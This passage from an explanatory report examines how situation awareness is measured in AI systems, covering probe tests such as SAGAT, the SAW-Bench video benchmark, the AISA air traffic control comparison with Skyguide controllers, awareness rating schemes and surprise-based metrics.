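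SAGAT and SPAM also predict performance, and to a similar extent, according to the meta-analyses that Green and colleagues cite. SART predicts it only weakly. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between SA in general and task performance. Sport may be an exception. Moens and colleagues report that SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance there, perhaps because physical ability matters so much.

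Different kinds of test often disagree. Most studies in the meta-review found no significant correlation between SART and the probe-based tests, although Wattearachchi and colleagues found one among 31 people who guided a simulated swarm of robots. One explanation is that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than SA. This is supported by a study of the Quantitative Assessment of Situation Awareness (QUASA), which asks operators factual questions and how confident they are in each answer. Higher SART scores were associated with higher confidence but lower accuracy.

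Moens and colleagues recommend SAGAT as the best current practice, but evidence on its reliability is limited. One review checked five studies for such evidence and found only two that had any, all of it positive but low quality. Reviews also disagree on whether the freezes disturb operators. None of the 11 studies that checked found that SAGAT worsened performance or workload, while six of 15 found that SPAM did.

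### A computational model takes SAGAT

*Modeling and Measuring Situation Awareness in Individuals and Teams*, by Gonzalez, Saner and colleagues, describes an early use of SAGAT on a machine. The researchers built a program in ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought, and connected it to a battlefield simulation called the OneSAF Test Bed. One module took in visual information from the simulation, a second tracked the location, status and type of units, a third formed and evaluated hypotheses about what those units were planning, and a fourth selected actions. The researchers could vary the scenario's complexity and the program's level of experience to see how these affected its situation awareness.

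To measure the program's SA, they asked it SAGAT questions about what it perceived, assessed and projected, as they would a person. They report that this worked, but their account gives no scores, so it shows only that researchers can put SAGAT questions to a program, not how well this program understood the battlefield. They also considered the model unvalidated until they could compare its answers with human SAGAT data, which were hard to obtain.

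They needed that comparison because they wanted a model of human SA. If people answer 70 per cent of the questions correctly, a program that answers 95 per cent correctly is a poor model of people, even though it is a better observer. For an evaluator who wants to know whether an AI interprets situations accurately, the program's higher score is the better result. Human scores are then only a benchmark to beat, and the evaluation depends on the answer key being correct.

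Gonzalez and colleagues later generated such models semi-automatically from the same kind of expert interviews that produce SAGAT questions, and used the models to predict how much SA a computer display would give its user. If evaluators then tested a model with questions from the same interviews, none of the questions would cover anything the experts had overlooked.

### Assumptions that fail for machines

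SAGAT hides the displays because people could otherwise look up the answers. As a result, it also tests memory. Gonzalez and colleagues describe an experiment in which people played a computer simulation over several days and answered questions with the display either covered or visible. Working memory predicted their scores only when the display was covered, and only then did the scores improve with practice. (Moens and colleagues report no support for a link between SAGAT and working memory across studies. The link weakened with practice in the experiment, so it may be hard to detect among trained professionals.)

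An AI that stores every radar update can state any aircraft's altitude with the display hidden, so a perfect score would show that the data arrived and that the storage works. It makes more sense to leave the data available and concentrate on comprehension and projection, because deleting the data before asking would measure a handicap that the evaluators had imposed.

A question such as "Will these two aircraft come into conflict?" directs the AI to the pair it should examine, so it may work out the correct answer without having noticed the problem beforehand. Green and colleagues propose a measure for military exercises that could help, though they stress that nobody has validated it. Testers list the facts that an operator ought to report, then record how many the operator reports, how many of the reports are correct, and how long the reports take. If a scenario contains 50 such facts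 and an AI reports 40 without a specific question about any of them, it must have picked them out itself. Testers would need to penalise false reports, because otherwise an AI could score well by reporting everything.

SPAM's response times are even harder to transfer to AI, because the same program would score better on a faster computer even if its interpretation were identical. Comparing its times with a controller's would be meaningless.

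Self-ratings depend on the subject having some insight into its own state, which is doubtful even for people. Several of SART's scales, such as arousal, also have no obvious meaning for a machine. A language model will still produce ten numbers, and evaluators could not tell from the formula that they were worthless. QUASA is more useful because evaluators can compare the AI's stated confidence in each answer with whether that answer is correct.

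Observer ratings rely on behaviour that indicates situation awareness in people, such as checking a monitor or asking a colleague for information. A machine may not show these signs, or it may write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its conclusion. The evidence for the tests' validity comes from studies of people, so it does not extend to AI either. A high SAGAT score might predict good performance in an AI too, but researchers would have to show this separately.

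### SAW-Bench: answers from the filming plan

Questions about recorded scenes can have reliable answers even without a simulator. *SAW-Bench* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can follow the position and movement of a person wearing a camera. It has 2,071 multiple-choice questions about 786 videos, which participants filmed with smart glasses in places such as lecture halls and car parks. For most of the videos, they followed planned routes or stood in planned positions. The models see only the video, so the people who made the answer key know more than the models do, as in ARFBench.

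| Task | Questions | People (%) | Gemini 3 Flash (%) | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position: corner, side or centre | 200 | 94.00 | 48.50 | Planned filming position |
| Direction between start and end | 834 | 89.39 | 41.13 | Two annotators, from the planned route |
| Shape of the route | 546 | 97.62 | 64.84 | Planned route |
| Way back to the start | 229 | 93.01 | 61.57 | Two annotators, from the planned route |
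| Change in the scene | 100 | 88.50 | 66.00 | Object deliberately moved during filming |
| Feasibility of an action | 162 | 79.01 | 70.99 | Assessment made during filming |
| All | 2,071 | 91.55 | 53.89 | |

Gemini 3 Flash was the best of 23 models, scoring 37.66 percentage points below people. A conference abstract, *Learning Situated Awareness in the Real World*, gives the gap as 31.97 points. GPT-5.2 scored 31.34 per cent without seeing the videos, only slightly above the 27.49 per cent expected from random guessing, so the questions require the video. The human score is the average of two graduate students who had unlimited time and could watch the full videos. Most models received two frames per second, but giving Gemini 3 Flash up to six did not improve its score. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 both now have successors, so these scores are not a guide to what current models can do.

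The answer key is stronger than Li and colleagues suggest when they describe all the answers as human-annotated. Only two of the tasks needed annotators, though these make up just over half of the questions. For those two tasks, the annotators worked from the known route and did not have to interpret the video. They agreed almost perfectly, with kappas of 0.987 and 0.952. They labelled each route once for all the videos that followed it, so any mistake would recur in every scene filmed along that route.

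A future model could therefore outscore people on this key. The key also helps to locate errors. When participants walked in a straight line while turning their heads from side to side, Gemini 3 Flash described the route as a zigzag in 60 per cent of cases. In one example, the model correctly perceived that the camera was rotating but mistook this for a change in walking direction, which is an error at the SA level of comprehension.

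The answer categories still depend on some human judgement. In one video from a lecture hall, the planned position was a corner, but all eight models whose answers Li and colleagues print answered "side", and several mentioned an aisle along the wall. The plan records where the participant was supposed to stand, but someone still had to decide where "near the corner" ends and "along the side" begins. The two students also differed on this task, scoring 98.5 and 89.5 per cent.

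The questions about feasible actions have a different weakness. One example is whether the wearer could touch a microwave using only an arm, without leaning or changing position. The wearer can tell, but a viewer has to estimate the distance and the wearer's arm length. People scored lowest on this task, at 79.01 per cent. Some of their errors may reflect information missing from the video, and no human or machine could reliably avoid those errors.

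SAW-Bench also leaves most of level 3 untested, since none of its tasks involves predicting what will happen next in the scene. *Towards Benchmarking Situational Awareness of Large Language Models*, by Tang, Chu and colleagues, does include future projection in its benchmark. Evaluators could stop a video early, ask what happens next, and take the correct answer from the rest of the video.

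## A comparison of machine and controller awareness in air traffic control

Samardžić and colleagues described an air traffic system with artificial situation awareness, scored it against working controllers, and concluded that the two were comparable. The comparison was part of AISA (AI Situational Awareness Foundation for Advancing Automation), a research project that the University of Zagreb led from 2020 to 2022. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European public-private partnership behind the project, repeats the conclusion in its official summary.

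The team had been more doubtful at the start. In *The Proposal of a Concept of Artificial Situational Awareness in ATC*, Radišić, Andraši and colleagues (2020) expected the machine's awareness to be far less comprehensive than a controller's, and asked how far the two could be compared at all.

### How the system monitors traffic

The AISA system stores facts in a knowledge graph as objects and the relations between them. For example, the graph can record that an aircraft is at flight level 300 (about 30,000 feet), that its controller has cleared it to flight level 340, and where its route leaves the sector (the block of airspace that one team of controllers handles). A reasoning engine applies rules to these facts, and machine learning modules predict flight paths, conflicts and traffic complexity.

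The rules encode controllers' monitoring tasks. Radišić and colleagues planned to write queries for each task with controllers, and to run them at short intervals so that the system would monitor traffic continuously. One rule checks whether a climbing aircraft will reach the level at which it has to enter the next sector. An aircraft that is 40 nautical miles from the exit point and flying at 480 knots has five minutes left, so if it still has to climb 4,000 feet, it needs to climb at 800 feet a minute. The system issues a warning if the aircraft is climbing at 600 feet a minute, but not if it is climbing at 1,000. Other rules only compare two stored numbers, such as an aircraft's actual speed and the speed its controller assigned.

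The team automated 46 of the 57 monitoring tasks in the project's plan. According to CORDIS, the system took about five seconds to process one snapshot of the traffic, close to the refresh rate of a controller's display. Tukarić, Samardžić and colleagues (2022) point out in *Artificial Situational Awareness Assessment of a Novel ATC Support System* that it did not yet work in real time. For the comparison, it processed recordings of simulations that controllers had already completed.

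### Twenty controllers and four scenarios

Twenty licensed controllers took part at Skyguide, the company that manages Swiss airspace. They worked in a sector they knew well but on an unfamiliar simulator. Each completed a training run, an exercise with light traffic, and four test scenarios in random order. Two people played the pilots, and two expert controllers helped with the simulator. The researchers recorded the traffic, the controllers' actions and their eye movements, and asked about workload and awareness in questionnaires.

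Each test scenario contained something out of the ordinary:

- **Crossing** (24 aircraft, 15 minutes) had several conflicts, one of them between three aircraft, and a pilot who flew past the assigned level.
- **High traffic** (27 aircraft, 15 minutes) had a pilot who ignored the first instruction to change speed. This did not come up in every run, because controllers could solve the underlying problem in other ways.
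- **Military** (32 aircraft, 23 minutes) had two reserved areas that were active in turn. Controllers had to send traffic around the active one and could offer shortcuts through the other.
- **Short** (19 aircraft, 5 minutes) had a pilot who did not descend when first told to.

The researchers randomly selected 20 of the 80 test recordings, six from each of the first three scenarios and two from the last. They then counted five kinds of event, which they called indicators. For each indicator, they defined what would reveal degraded awareness in a controller and in the system.

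| Indicator | Lapse by a controller | Lapse by the system |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to the next sector | Aircraft crosses the boundary without a transfer, or without clearance to its exit level | No transfer message two minutes before the boundary, or no warning that the aircraft will miss its exit level |
| Pilot does not comply | No correction within 30 seconds | No message about the wrong route, level or speed |
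| New flight | Controller has not accepted it on the display 30 seconds after the pilot's first call | No message that the pilot has called |
| Reserved airspace | Aircraft enters an active area | No warning that a route crosses an active area, or no message about aircraft that could use a reopened one |
| Conflict | The simulator's short-term conflict alert goes off | Predicted minimum distance is greater than the actual one |

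The answer key consists of the recorded traffic and these criteria, and the controllers' performance serves only as the benchmark.

The two sets of criteria measure slightly different things, because a controller has to act, while the system only has to produce a message. A controller who notices a deviation but deals with a more urgent conflict first may exceed the 30 seconds and be marked as having a lapse, although she understood both problems. The system never has to choose which problem to handle first, but it gets no 30-second allowance.

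Controllers also differ in how quickly they like to act. ZHAW's *Improving airspace surveillance with human-machine teams*, an account by the Swiss university that ran the experiments, describes some controllers who gathered several pieces of information before passing them to the pilots together, and others who passed on each piece promptly. All of them kept traffic safe and efficient, but a time limit can make the first group look less aware.

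The tasks differ most for new flights. A controller has to accept the right aircraft on the display. The system was not connected to that part of the display, so a person had to check whether the controller had done so. The system received credit for reporting that the pilot had called.

### The claim that the system caught every lapse

The controllers had 43 lapses in 1,496 events, and the system had ten.

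| Indicator | Events | Controllers' lapses | System's lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot does not comply | 458 | 18 (3.9%) | 0 |
| Transfer to the next sector | 307 | 4 (1.3%) | 0 |
| New flight | 533 | 4 (0.8%) | 0 |
| Reserved airspace | 120 | 1 (0.8%) | 0 |
| Conflict | 78 | 16 (20.5%) | 10 (12.8%) |
| All | 1,496 | 43 (2.9%) | 10 (0.7%) |

The paper's abstract claims that the system can identify and complement *all* occurrences of degraded human awareness. This fits the 27 lapses that did not involve conflicts, since the system had no lapses of its own on those indicators. (It fits the four lapses on new flights only loosely, because the system could not see that the controller had failed to accept the aircraft.)

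The claim does not follow for the 16 conflicts that the controllers handled too late. The system missed ten of the 78 conflicts, and the paper does not report which ten. The abstract is right only if the controllers handled all ten in time. If the two sets of misses were unrelated, on average about two of the system's ten would be among the controllers' 16, and the chance of no overlap would be less than 9 per cent. If some conflicts are hard for both people and machines, the chance is lower still.

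Samardžić and colleagues attribute the ten misses to the machine learning module, not to the rules. They are more careful in their conclusion than in their abstract, because in the conclusion they say the system succeeded except at conflict detection. Radišić nevertheless later told CORDIS that the system had "no lapses in situational awareness".

### False alarms and the conflict module

The count of lapses leaves out false alarms, so a system that predicted a minimum distance of zero for every pair of aircraft would get a perfect score on conflicts.

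The project did look at false alarms in *Deliverable 5.2* (Häusler Hermann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), its report on its two experiments with controllers. *Deliverable 5.2* compared human and machine awareness using questions about the traffic. The controllers and the system agreed only partly about conflicts, and both missed some and reported others that did not exist. The system was better than the controllers at noticing less obvious problems, such as aircraft that did not follow instructions, which matches the result for non-compliance in the table.

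Häusler Hermann and colleagues report that the conflict module was 70 per cent accurate and that its predictions were partly inaccurate and partly inconsistent. The other analysis found that the system detected 87 per cent of conflicts. Both figures can be correct, because accuracy may also count harmless aircraft pairs. If a sample contained equal numbers of conflicts and harmless pairs, a module that detected 87 per cent of the conflicts and was 70 per cent accurate overall would raise a false alarm on 47 per cent of the harmless pairs. The real proportions may have been quite different. Radišić was more favourable in an interview with the SESAR Joint Undertaking, saying that the machine learning models predicted all the serious conflicts, provided they had enough training data.

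The second experiment tested whether the system's output helped a different group of controllers. They answered questions about the traffic and soon afterwards received the machine's answers. According to ZHAW, they then tended to rate their own awareness somewhat lower. ZHAW takes this as a sign that the set-up improved their monitoring, but lower ratings could also mean that they deferred to the machine, including on conflicts where it was wrong. Häusler Hermann and colleagues offer better evidence of a benefit. Controllers who received the system's messages detected some conflicts earlier and solved them faster. However, the messages were spoken, which distracted the controllers and added to their workload.

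### From the scores to "comparable"

Samardžić and colleagues compared the scores using an analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages of two groups differ by more than chance would explain. They report a significant difference for all five indicators together (F(1,198) = 4.074, p = 0.045). This suggests that the machine did better than the controllers on these measures. It is not evidence that the two were equal, and the paper doesn't define how large a difference would still count as "comparable".

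The test's 198 degrees of freedom imply 100 independent scores on each side, but these are five scores from each of 20 controllers or recordings, and scores from the same person are likely to be related. The paper also reports a significant result for a single indicator, with F(1,38) = 4.098 and p = 0.013. These figures are inconsistent. With those degrees of freedom, 4.098 is the threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level, so it was probably printed in place of the actual result.

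The controllers' scores are also a poor guide to how well they perform at work. They had to do their planning colleague's job as well as their own, on a simulator that lacked some of their usual safety tools. Samardžić and colleagues call a comparison with real operational performance inappropriate, and suggest that the controllers may have missed deviations because they normally rely on such tools. "Human situational awareness" in the paper's title therefore refers to the awareness of controllers working without their usual support.

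### One list of tasks behind the system and the test

The paper's method section confirms that the system's rules and the test have a common source. The researchers selected nine of the tasks they had automated and based the five indicators on them. They also gave priority to tasks that could detect the indicators, so the choice of tasks depended on the indicators too. None of the 11 tasks they had failed to automate was selected, so those failures could not count against the system.

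The people involved also overlapped. The University of Zagreb's *AISA team in Zurich* reports that the scenarios came from the university, and ZHAW adds that Zagreb researchers later assessed the machine's reliability.

The results are still informative, because few controllers would dispute that an aircraft should stay out of an active military area, and the system could have failed the test, as it did on some conflicts. Outside conflict detection, it had no lapses in 1,418 events. If these events were independent, its true failure rate would be below about 0.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. They came from only four scenarios, so the evidence is weaker, but it suggests that the software applied its rules correctly to clean simulator data. The results also suggest a practical use, since controllers failed to correct 18 of 458 deviations in time, and a machine that compares every aircraft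 with its clearance every few seconds could have pointed these out.

The experiment cannot show how much of a controller's awareness the list covers. Let *q* be the share of important events that are on the list, *s* the share of listed events that an observer catches, and *u* the share of unlisted events that the observer catches. Then

overall share caught = *qs* + (1 − *q*)*u*

The experiment estimates only *s*, which is 0.993 for the system and 0.971 for the controllers. Suppose the list covers 80 per cent of important events, and that controllers catch 70 per cent of the rest while the system catches none. The system then catches 79 per cent of all important events and the controllers 92 per cent. On these assumptions, the system catches more than the controllers only if the list covers more than about 97 per cent of important events.

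For example, a pilot's slow, confused replies may be a sign of oxygen shortage. None of the five indicators covers such replies, so the comparison does not count whether a controller notices them or the system misses them. It therefore supports the claim that AISA catches specified lapses, but does not show whether AISA would recognise a dangerous situation that nobody had specified.

Radišić and colleagues had considered a test that might have gone further, using SASHA_L, a method for assessing controllers' awareness. An expert watches the simulation and makes up questions as it unfolds, so the questions need not follow a list. The team planned to put the same questions to the machine by writing a database query for each. But a person who turns "Is anything wrong with this pilot?" into a query has to decide which data would reveal the problem, and so does part of the interpretation for the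 machine. A fairer test would use events chosen by controllers who had not seen the rules, with no changes to the system after they had chosen.

The AISA team did not claim that its system understood traffic in general as a person does. In the same year as the comparison, Tukarić and colleagues called human-level situation awareness in AI "still an unattainable goal". Readers who see only the comparison paper's title could easily think otherwise.

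### AWARE: comparing controllers with the machine

AISA's successor, AWARE (Achieving Human-Machine Collaboration with Artificial Situational Awareness), runs from June 2024 to December 2026, according to the University of Zagreb's *AWARE*. The AISA system interpreted the traffic but had little information about the controller. AWARE is meant to infer controllers' intentions and workload, partly from where they look and how they use their workstation. It can then adapt its help, for example by supporting a controller's current task or taking over another. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the project also connects the system to Polaris, an actual air traffic management system, whereas AISA used a research simulator.

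AWARE has not yet published an evaluation of the complete assistant. The periodic report covers the first year, up to May 2025, and describes plans, scenarios and software development. The public documents on CORDIS's *Achieving Human-Machine Collaboration with Artificial Situational Awareness* include a method for assessing controllers' intent and a report on attention tracking, but no test results for the complete assistant. Tomašković's (2026) *AWARE Open Day Held at Tern Systems Headquarters in Iceland* reports that the project held an open day for more than fifty participants in June 2026. The University of Zagreb lists the awareness system and the attention-tracking tools among the "key results" presented there.

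The new project also reverses the comparison. In AISA, the controllers were the benchmark for the machine. AWARE's project description on CORDIS describes assessing controllers' awareness "compared to machine situation awareness", and comparing their attention with the tasks the machine identifies as needing to be solved. This could help a controller who has overlooked a conflict. But if a controller is watching an aircraft because its pilot sounds confused, and the system has no rule for that, it may classify her as having lost track of the situation.

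## Standards drawn from the system itself

In the AISA experiment, the simulator recorded the aircraft's positions, so the researchers did not need an expert's opinion on where each one was. Evaluators can also check an AI against a written list of capabilities, or compare its predictions with what it later observes, without asking experts about each situation.

### The recorded state of the monitored system

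SAGAT compares people's answers with the simulator's record. That record is an excellent standard for perception, and an AI that reads altitudes more accurately than controllers scores higher than they do. The record also covers every aircraft at every moment, which no panel of experts could do.

The resulting percentage can still mislead. If there are 24 aircraft in a sector and an AI misreads one altitude, it scores 96 per cent, even if that aircraft is about to cross another's path. *Situation Awareness for Autonomous Agents* (Dahn, Fuchs and Gross, 2018) rejects such percentages. It counts a fact as relevant if taking it into account would change the agent's decision, and it does not count an agent as situation-aware if the agent lacks even one relevant fact. This all-or-nothing rule is too coarse for comparing two AI systems that both make mistakes, but evaluators could use its relevance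 test to report a separate score for the readings that would change a decision.

Outside a simulation, the record comes from sensors, often the same ones the AI reads. Civil radars normally obtain an aircraft's altitude from its transponder, which transmits the altimeter's reading. If a faulty transponder transmits 35,000 feet while the aircraft flies at 34,000, the AI's answer and the record will both be 35,000, and the evaluators will mark the answer correct. A second radar would not reveal the error, because it would receive the same number from the transponder.

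An AI that catches errors in the feed loses points, as it would with a faulty expert key. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 recorded altitudes are wrong. An AI that copies the feed scores 100 per cent but is right 99 per cent of the time. Another AI compares the feed with what pilots say on the radio and corrects six of the ten errors. It scores 99.4 per cent, although it is right 99.6 per cent of the time.

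According to Tukarić and colleagues, AISA received flight levels, speeds and positions from the simulator and made no measurements of its own, and the conversion of this data allowed only one interpretation of each value. Testing AISA's perception against the simulator's record would therefore mainly show whether the software had converted the files correctly.

In a simulation, evaluators can solve this problem by keeping the true altitude for the answer key, giving the AI a corrupted one, and checking whether it detects that something is wrong. In real operations, they need a measurement that does not share the fault, and sometimes there is none. Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making* that the operators of a real spacecraft do not know its true state and have to plan manoeuvres from an estimate.

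The AI may also have written part of the record. *Governing the Transition to Action* (Hildebrandt, 2026) proposes a design for simulated air traffic control in which AI agents enter the current traffic picture and any active conflicts into a shared database. Evaluators who took their answer key from that database would be comparing the AI with itself. However, the design records the time and an agent's identifier for every change, so evaluators could remove the AI's own entries first.

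### The classification of AISA

Written requirements can describe either the traffic or the AI. The five-mile separation minimum is a requirement for traffic, and evaluators can compare it with recorded positions to determine whether two aircraft came too close. A requirement for the AI describes a function it should have, such as keeping a history of each aircraft's altitude. Evaluators can check that the function exists without examining any of the AI's interpretations.

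The AISA team used a scheme of this kind. Jantsch and Tammemae (2014), in *A framework of awareness for artificial subjects*, had small devices in mind, such as a battery-powered patch that monitors a person's heart and temperature. The patch has to assess whether its wearer is well, whether its sensors work and whether its battery will last. They wanted to know which techniques would make such devices behave more robustly at an acceptable cost.

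Tukarić and colleagues applied the scheme to AISA. It has seven conditions:

| Condition | Requirement | Evidence from AISA |
|---|---|---|
| C.1 Meaning | Derives the values of a property from measurements by a meaningful interpretation | Takes flight data from the simulator |
| C.2 Robustness | The interpretation is robust | Rules catch some faulty inputs |
| C.3 Attribution | Rates values as desirable or undesirable | Compares actual with cleared values |
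| C.4 Appropriateness | Reacts appropriately to what it perceives | Stores values, derives others and issues messages |
| C.5 History | Tracks how a property changes over time | Stores every snapshot of the traffic |
| C.6 Goals | Assesses how well it meets all its goals | Checks whether aircraft have reached their cleared values |
| C.7 Goal history | Assesses whether its performance is improving | Stores the results of those checks |

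Combinations of these conditions, with some further requirements, define six awareness levels. (They are unrelated to the three levels of SA.)

| Awareness level | Requirement | Evidence from AISA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C.1 to C.4; the same input always gives the same output | Ordinary program code |
| 1 | C.1 to C.4; tries to reduce the gap between actual and target values | Messages that prompt the controller to act |
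| 2 | C.1 to C.4 and C.6; monitors both itself and its environment, and acts on the results | Checks on the conflict detection module |
| 3 | Level 2, with C.5 and C.7 | Stored snapshots and messages |
| 4 | Level 3; simulates the effects of possible actions and can search for the best | Machine learning predictions for altered traffic data |
| 5 | Also distinguishes itself, its environment and its peers | Exit levels agreed with neighbouring air traffic services |

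The obstacle was C.2. AISA checks its input with rules written in SHACL, a language for testing whether the data in a knowledge graph meet stated constraints. A rule might reject an aircraft with no flight level. Tukarić and colleagues acknowledge that the rules catch only some faulty inputs, so they count C.2 as partly met. Because every level requires C.2, they rate AISA as meeting levels 0 to 5 only conditionally.

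They suggest that checks on all inputs, or a second layer of checks, could confirm the rating. But a check can cover every input and still accept the faulty transponder's reading of 35,000 feet, because that altitude is plausible. AISA could then reach level 5 without conditions while having the wrong position for the aircraft.

The result also depends on where the assessors draw the system's boundary. Tukarić and colleagues put the simulator and the controller outside it. On a strict reading, AISA then fails the requirement for level 1, because it only sends a message and the controller has to close the gap between the actual and target values. The assessors count the controller's response anyway. If they had included the controller in the system, it would clearly meet the requirement, but the rating would describe a team of human and machine. If they had also included the radar, the system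 would make its own measurements, as C.1 literally requires, but the assessors would also have to count radar faults against its robustness. Tukarić and colleagues expect that a fully developed system could include both controllers and raw data sources, and that this might change its level.

At each level, they also judge the whole system by its best-performing component. That works for establishing whether a capability exists somewhere in the system, but a chain of processing can fail at its weakest component. The evidence for level 2 includes AISA's checks on its own conflict detection module, which compare the module's inputs with its training data and its outputs with basic calculations. Yet the module missed ten of the 78 conflicts in the comparison with controllers. None of the six levels sets a minimum accuracy, so AISA could have received the same rating whether the module was right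 70 or 99 per cent of the time.

Jantsch and Tammemae's article gives no method for applying the scheme to an existing system, so the AISA team had to interpret it. The team says that such details are best left to a system's creators, and that clearer but more restrictive wording would have excluded many systems, including AISA. A rating that depends so much on a generous reading is weak evidence of awareness. The exercise was more useful as an engineering review, because it identified input checking as the part of AISA that most needed work.

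### Ten requirements for AI built on language models

Hildebrandt's requirements are for AI systems that use large language models to support operators in safety-critical work. Real-time perception, structured comprehension and projection correspond to the three levels of SA. The system must also:

- retain its operational history, from seconds to weeks;
- let operators inspect its internal state;
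- estimate each operator's workload, attention and awareness;
- keep a trail from source data to output;
- follow explicit rules for moving from assessment to action;
- reconcile conflicting assessments by its own agents;
- monitor its own reliability.

Hildebrandt rates three types of architecture against this list. A language model on its own gets "minimal" for comprehension and projection and "not supported" for everything else. A model that retrieves documents before it answers gets "partial" for four requirements. A group of AI agents that share a knowledge graph gets "supported" for all ten.

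The table describes these ratings as "in-principle capability", and Hildebrandt has not yet built and tested a prototype. Even in principle, it is odd that projection drops from "minimal" to "not supported" when the language model can also retrieve documents, because retrieval does not remove any of the model's existing abilities. "Supported" seems to mean that the design has a place for a function. Self-monitoring is also rated "supported", yet Hildebrandt calls it the hardest requirement and leaves open how far current technology can achieve it. One reason is that evaluators need the ground truth to check whether an AI's confidence is justified, and this is available in simulation but hard to establish in operations.

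One of Hildebrandt's examples shows how a system could meet a requirement and still be wrong. A conflict detector warns of a conflict in four minutes, but a second agent forecasts that it will resolve itself. The system has to detect the contradiction and reconcile the two assessments before anything reaches the controller. If it settles on the wrong assessment, the resulting picture is just as coherent. Hildebrandt adds that agents built on the same language model probably make the same systematic mistakes, in which case there may be no contradiction to detect.

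An error in the stored rules could also pass unnoticed. In Hildebrandt's design, the conflict detector looks up the separation minimum in the knowledge graph, and only experts can change that minimum. If an expert entered three nautical miles where the rule is five, every agent would use the same wrong number, and the system would overlook aircraft that will pass four miles apart. It would still integrate its data, its agents would still agree, and its log would still correctly trace each conclusion to the stored rule. Investigators could use the log to find the error, but only after something else had shown that there was one.

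### *Just aware enough*: requirements for the evaluation

Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, set requirements for the evaluation instead of the AI. By awareness they mean a system's abilities to process, store and use information in pursuit of a goal. They want to compare systems as different as a swarm of delivery robots and a program that classifies medical images, and they propose four desiderata:

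- The evaluation must suit the domain in which the system works.
- It must score different dimensions of awareness separately. The provisional list is spatial, temporal, metacognitive (monitoring its own processing), agentive (assessing its possible actions) and self-awareness (monitoring its physical state).
- It must work at different scales, since tests of single drones may miss what a swarm can do.
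- It must predict performance on tasks, while also identifying general abilities.

The fourth makes this framework more demanding than a list of components. Crossing one room doesn't show that a robot can navigate in general, so evaluators need a set of tasks in which the light, obstacles and surroundings vary. Meertens and colleagues suggest measuring how consistently the system succeeds, how well it copes with disturbances, and whether it can handle new conditions. By this standard a thermostat is not aware, because it cannot adapt its response or combine temperature with other information. In Jantsch and Tammemae's scheme, however, a similar control loop is an example of what level 1 requires.

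Meertens and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lee and others that gives a reason not to award points for information alone. A swarm of robots moved boxes in a simulated or real warehouse. The robots knew either each box's exact location or only its quadrant, and could either detect a fault or diagnose it. The robots with the most information, which knew exact locations and could diagnose faults, were not the most efficient.

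By design, the framework's users choose the tasks and metrics, so it does not yet provide correct answers to compare a system's interpretations against. A system can also succeed at a task while misinterpreting the situation. For example, a robot may avoid an obstacle that it has mistaken for another robot, and an evaluation that records only collisions would count this as a success.

### Surprise

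An AI that makes predictions can compare them with its later observations, and the gap between the two is called surprise. Dahn and colleagues proposed it as a measure of a robot's situation awareness because the robot can calculate it while working, without an expert who knows the task. By their rule, an agent was situation-aware at time *t* − 1 if

*R̂*ₜ ⊆ *R*ₜ

where *R̂*ₜ is the set of relevant facts that it predicted for time *t*, and *R*ₜ is its complete representation of the situation at time *t*. One failed prediction shows that the agent was not aware, because either its model was wrong or it had left out something relevant.

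The researchers demonstrated the idea with a robot arm and a person who pressed coloured buttons that stood for steps in a task. The robot at first predicted that only its own actions would advance the task. When the person took a shortcut, the result contradicted this prediction, and the robot added a rule that allowed for such actions. The researchers had supplied the rules it could choose from, and they report no scores, so the demonstration illustrates the method but does not test its accuracy.

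The two aircraft from the start of the report show what surprise can miss. The first is 35 nautical miles and the second 36 from the point where their routes cross at a right angle, and both fly at 34,000 feet and 480 knots. Just after three AI systems have made their predictions, the second aircraft slows to 450 knots. Four minutes later, the first is three nautical miles from the crossing, as expected, but the second is six away instead of four. They are √(3² + 6²) ≈ 6.7 nautical miles apart instead of 5. If nobody intervenes, they will pass 2.3 nautical miles apart about half a minute later.

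| AI | Prediction for four minutes ahead | What it then observes | Surprise | Warns of the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Aircraft 5.0 nautical miles apart | 6.7 nautical miles | 1.7 nautical miles | Yes |
| B | Both aircraft at 34,000 feet | Both at 34,000 feet | None | No |
| C | Second aircraft at 35,000 feet | 35,000 feet (misread) | None | No |

Surprise here is the absolute difference between the predicted and observed values, one of the measures listed in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022). Only the AI that correctly warned of the conflict has a surprise above zero.

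AI B avoided surprise by predicting very little. The formula has the same weakness, since an agent that predicts nothing can never fail when the empty set is a subset of every set. Dahn and colleagues acknowledge that a relevant fact missing from the agent's representation will not cause surprise. They add that the omission may lead to a bad decision, but its effects can take time to appear.

AI C reads the second aircraft's altitude as a thousand feet too high every time, and so concludes that the two will pass safely one above the other. If *x* is the true altitude, *x̂* is what the AI would have predicted from correct readings, and *b* is its constant error, then

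surprise = |(*x̂* + *b*) − (*x* + *b*)| = |*x̂* − *x*|

The error cancels out, so a fault that was there from the beginning never causes surprise. A fault that begins during the flight would cause surprise once, when the reading jumps.

Dahn and colleagues conclude that surprise can show that an agent lacked situation awareness, but not that the agent had it. They also say that SART and similar methods can detect an agent's false belief that it is aware. SAGAT can do this because it has an answer key, but SART can't because it has none.

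### Surprise with probabilities

Other measures take into account how certain the AI was. The surprise index, which Ratheesh and colleagues apply to simulated spacecraft, adds up the probabilities of all the outcomes that the AI's model considered less likely than the one that occurred:

SI(*e*) = Σ *P*(*e*′), over all *e*′ with *P*(*e*′) < *P*(*e*)

The index runs from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning less surprise. It is useful when operators cannot see inside the AI that steers a spacecraft, because they may still detect a misfiring thruster from the spacecraft's observed path. But the probabilities come from the assumed model, so a high index means only that the observations fit that model.

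If AI A had predicted a distance of 5 nautical miles, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1, the observed 6.7 would have a surprise index of about 0.09, which is fairly surprising. The index here uses an integral instead of a sum because distance is continuous. With a standard deviation of 5, the index would be 0.73. The central prediction would be the same, but the wider forecast would be much less useful to a controller. An AI can thus reduce its apparent surprise by reporting more uncertainty.

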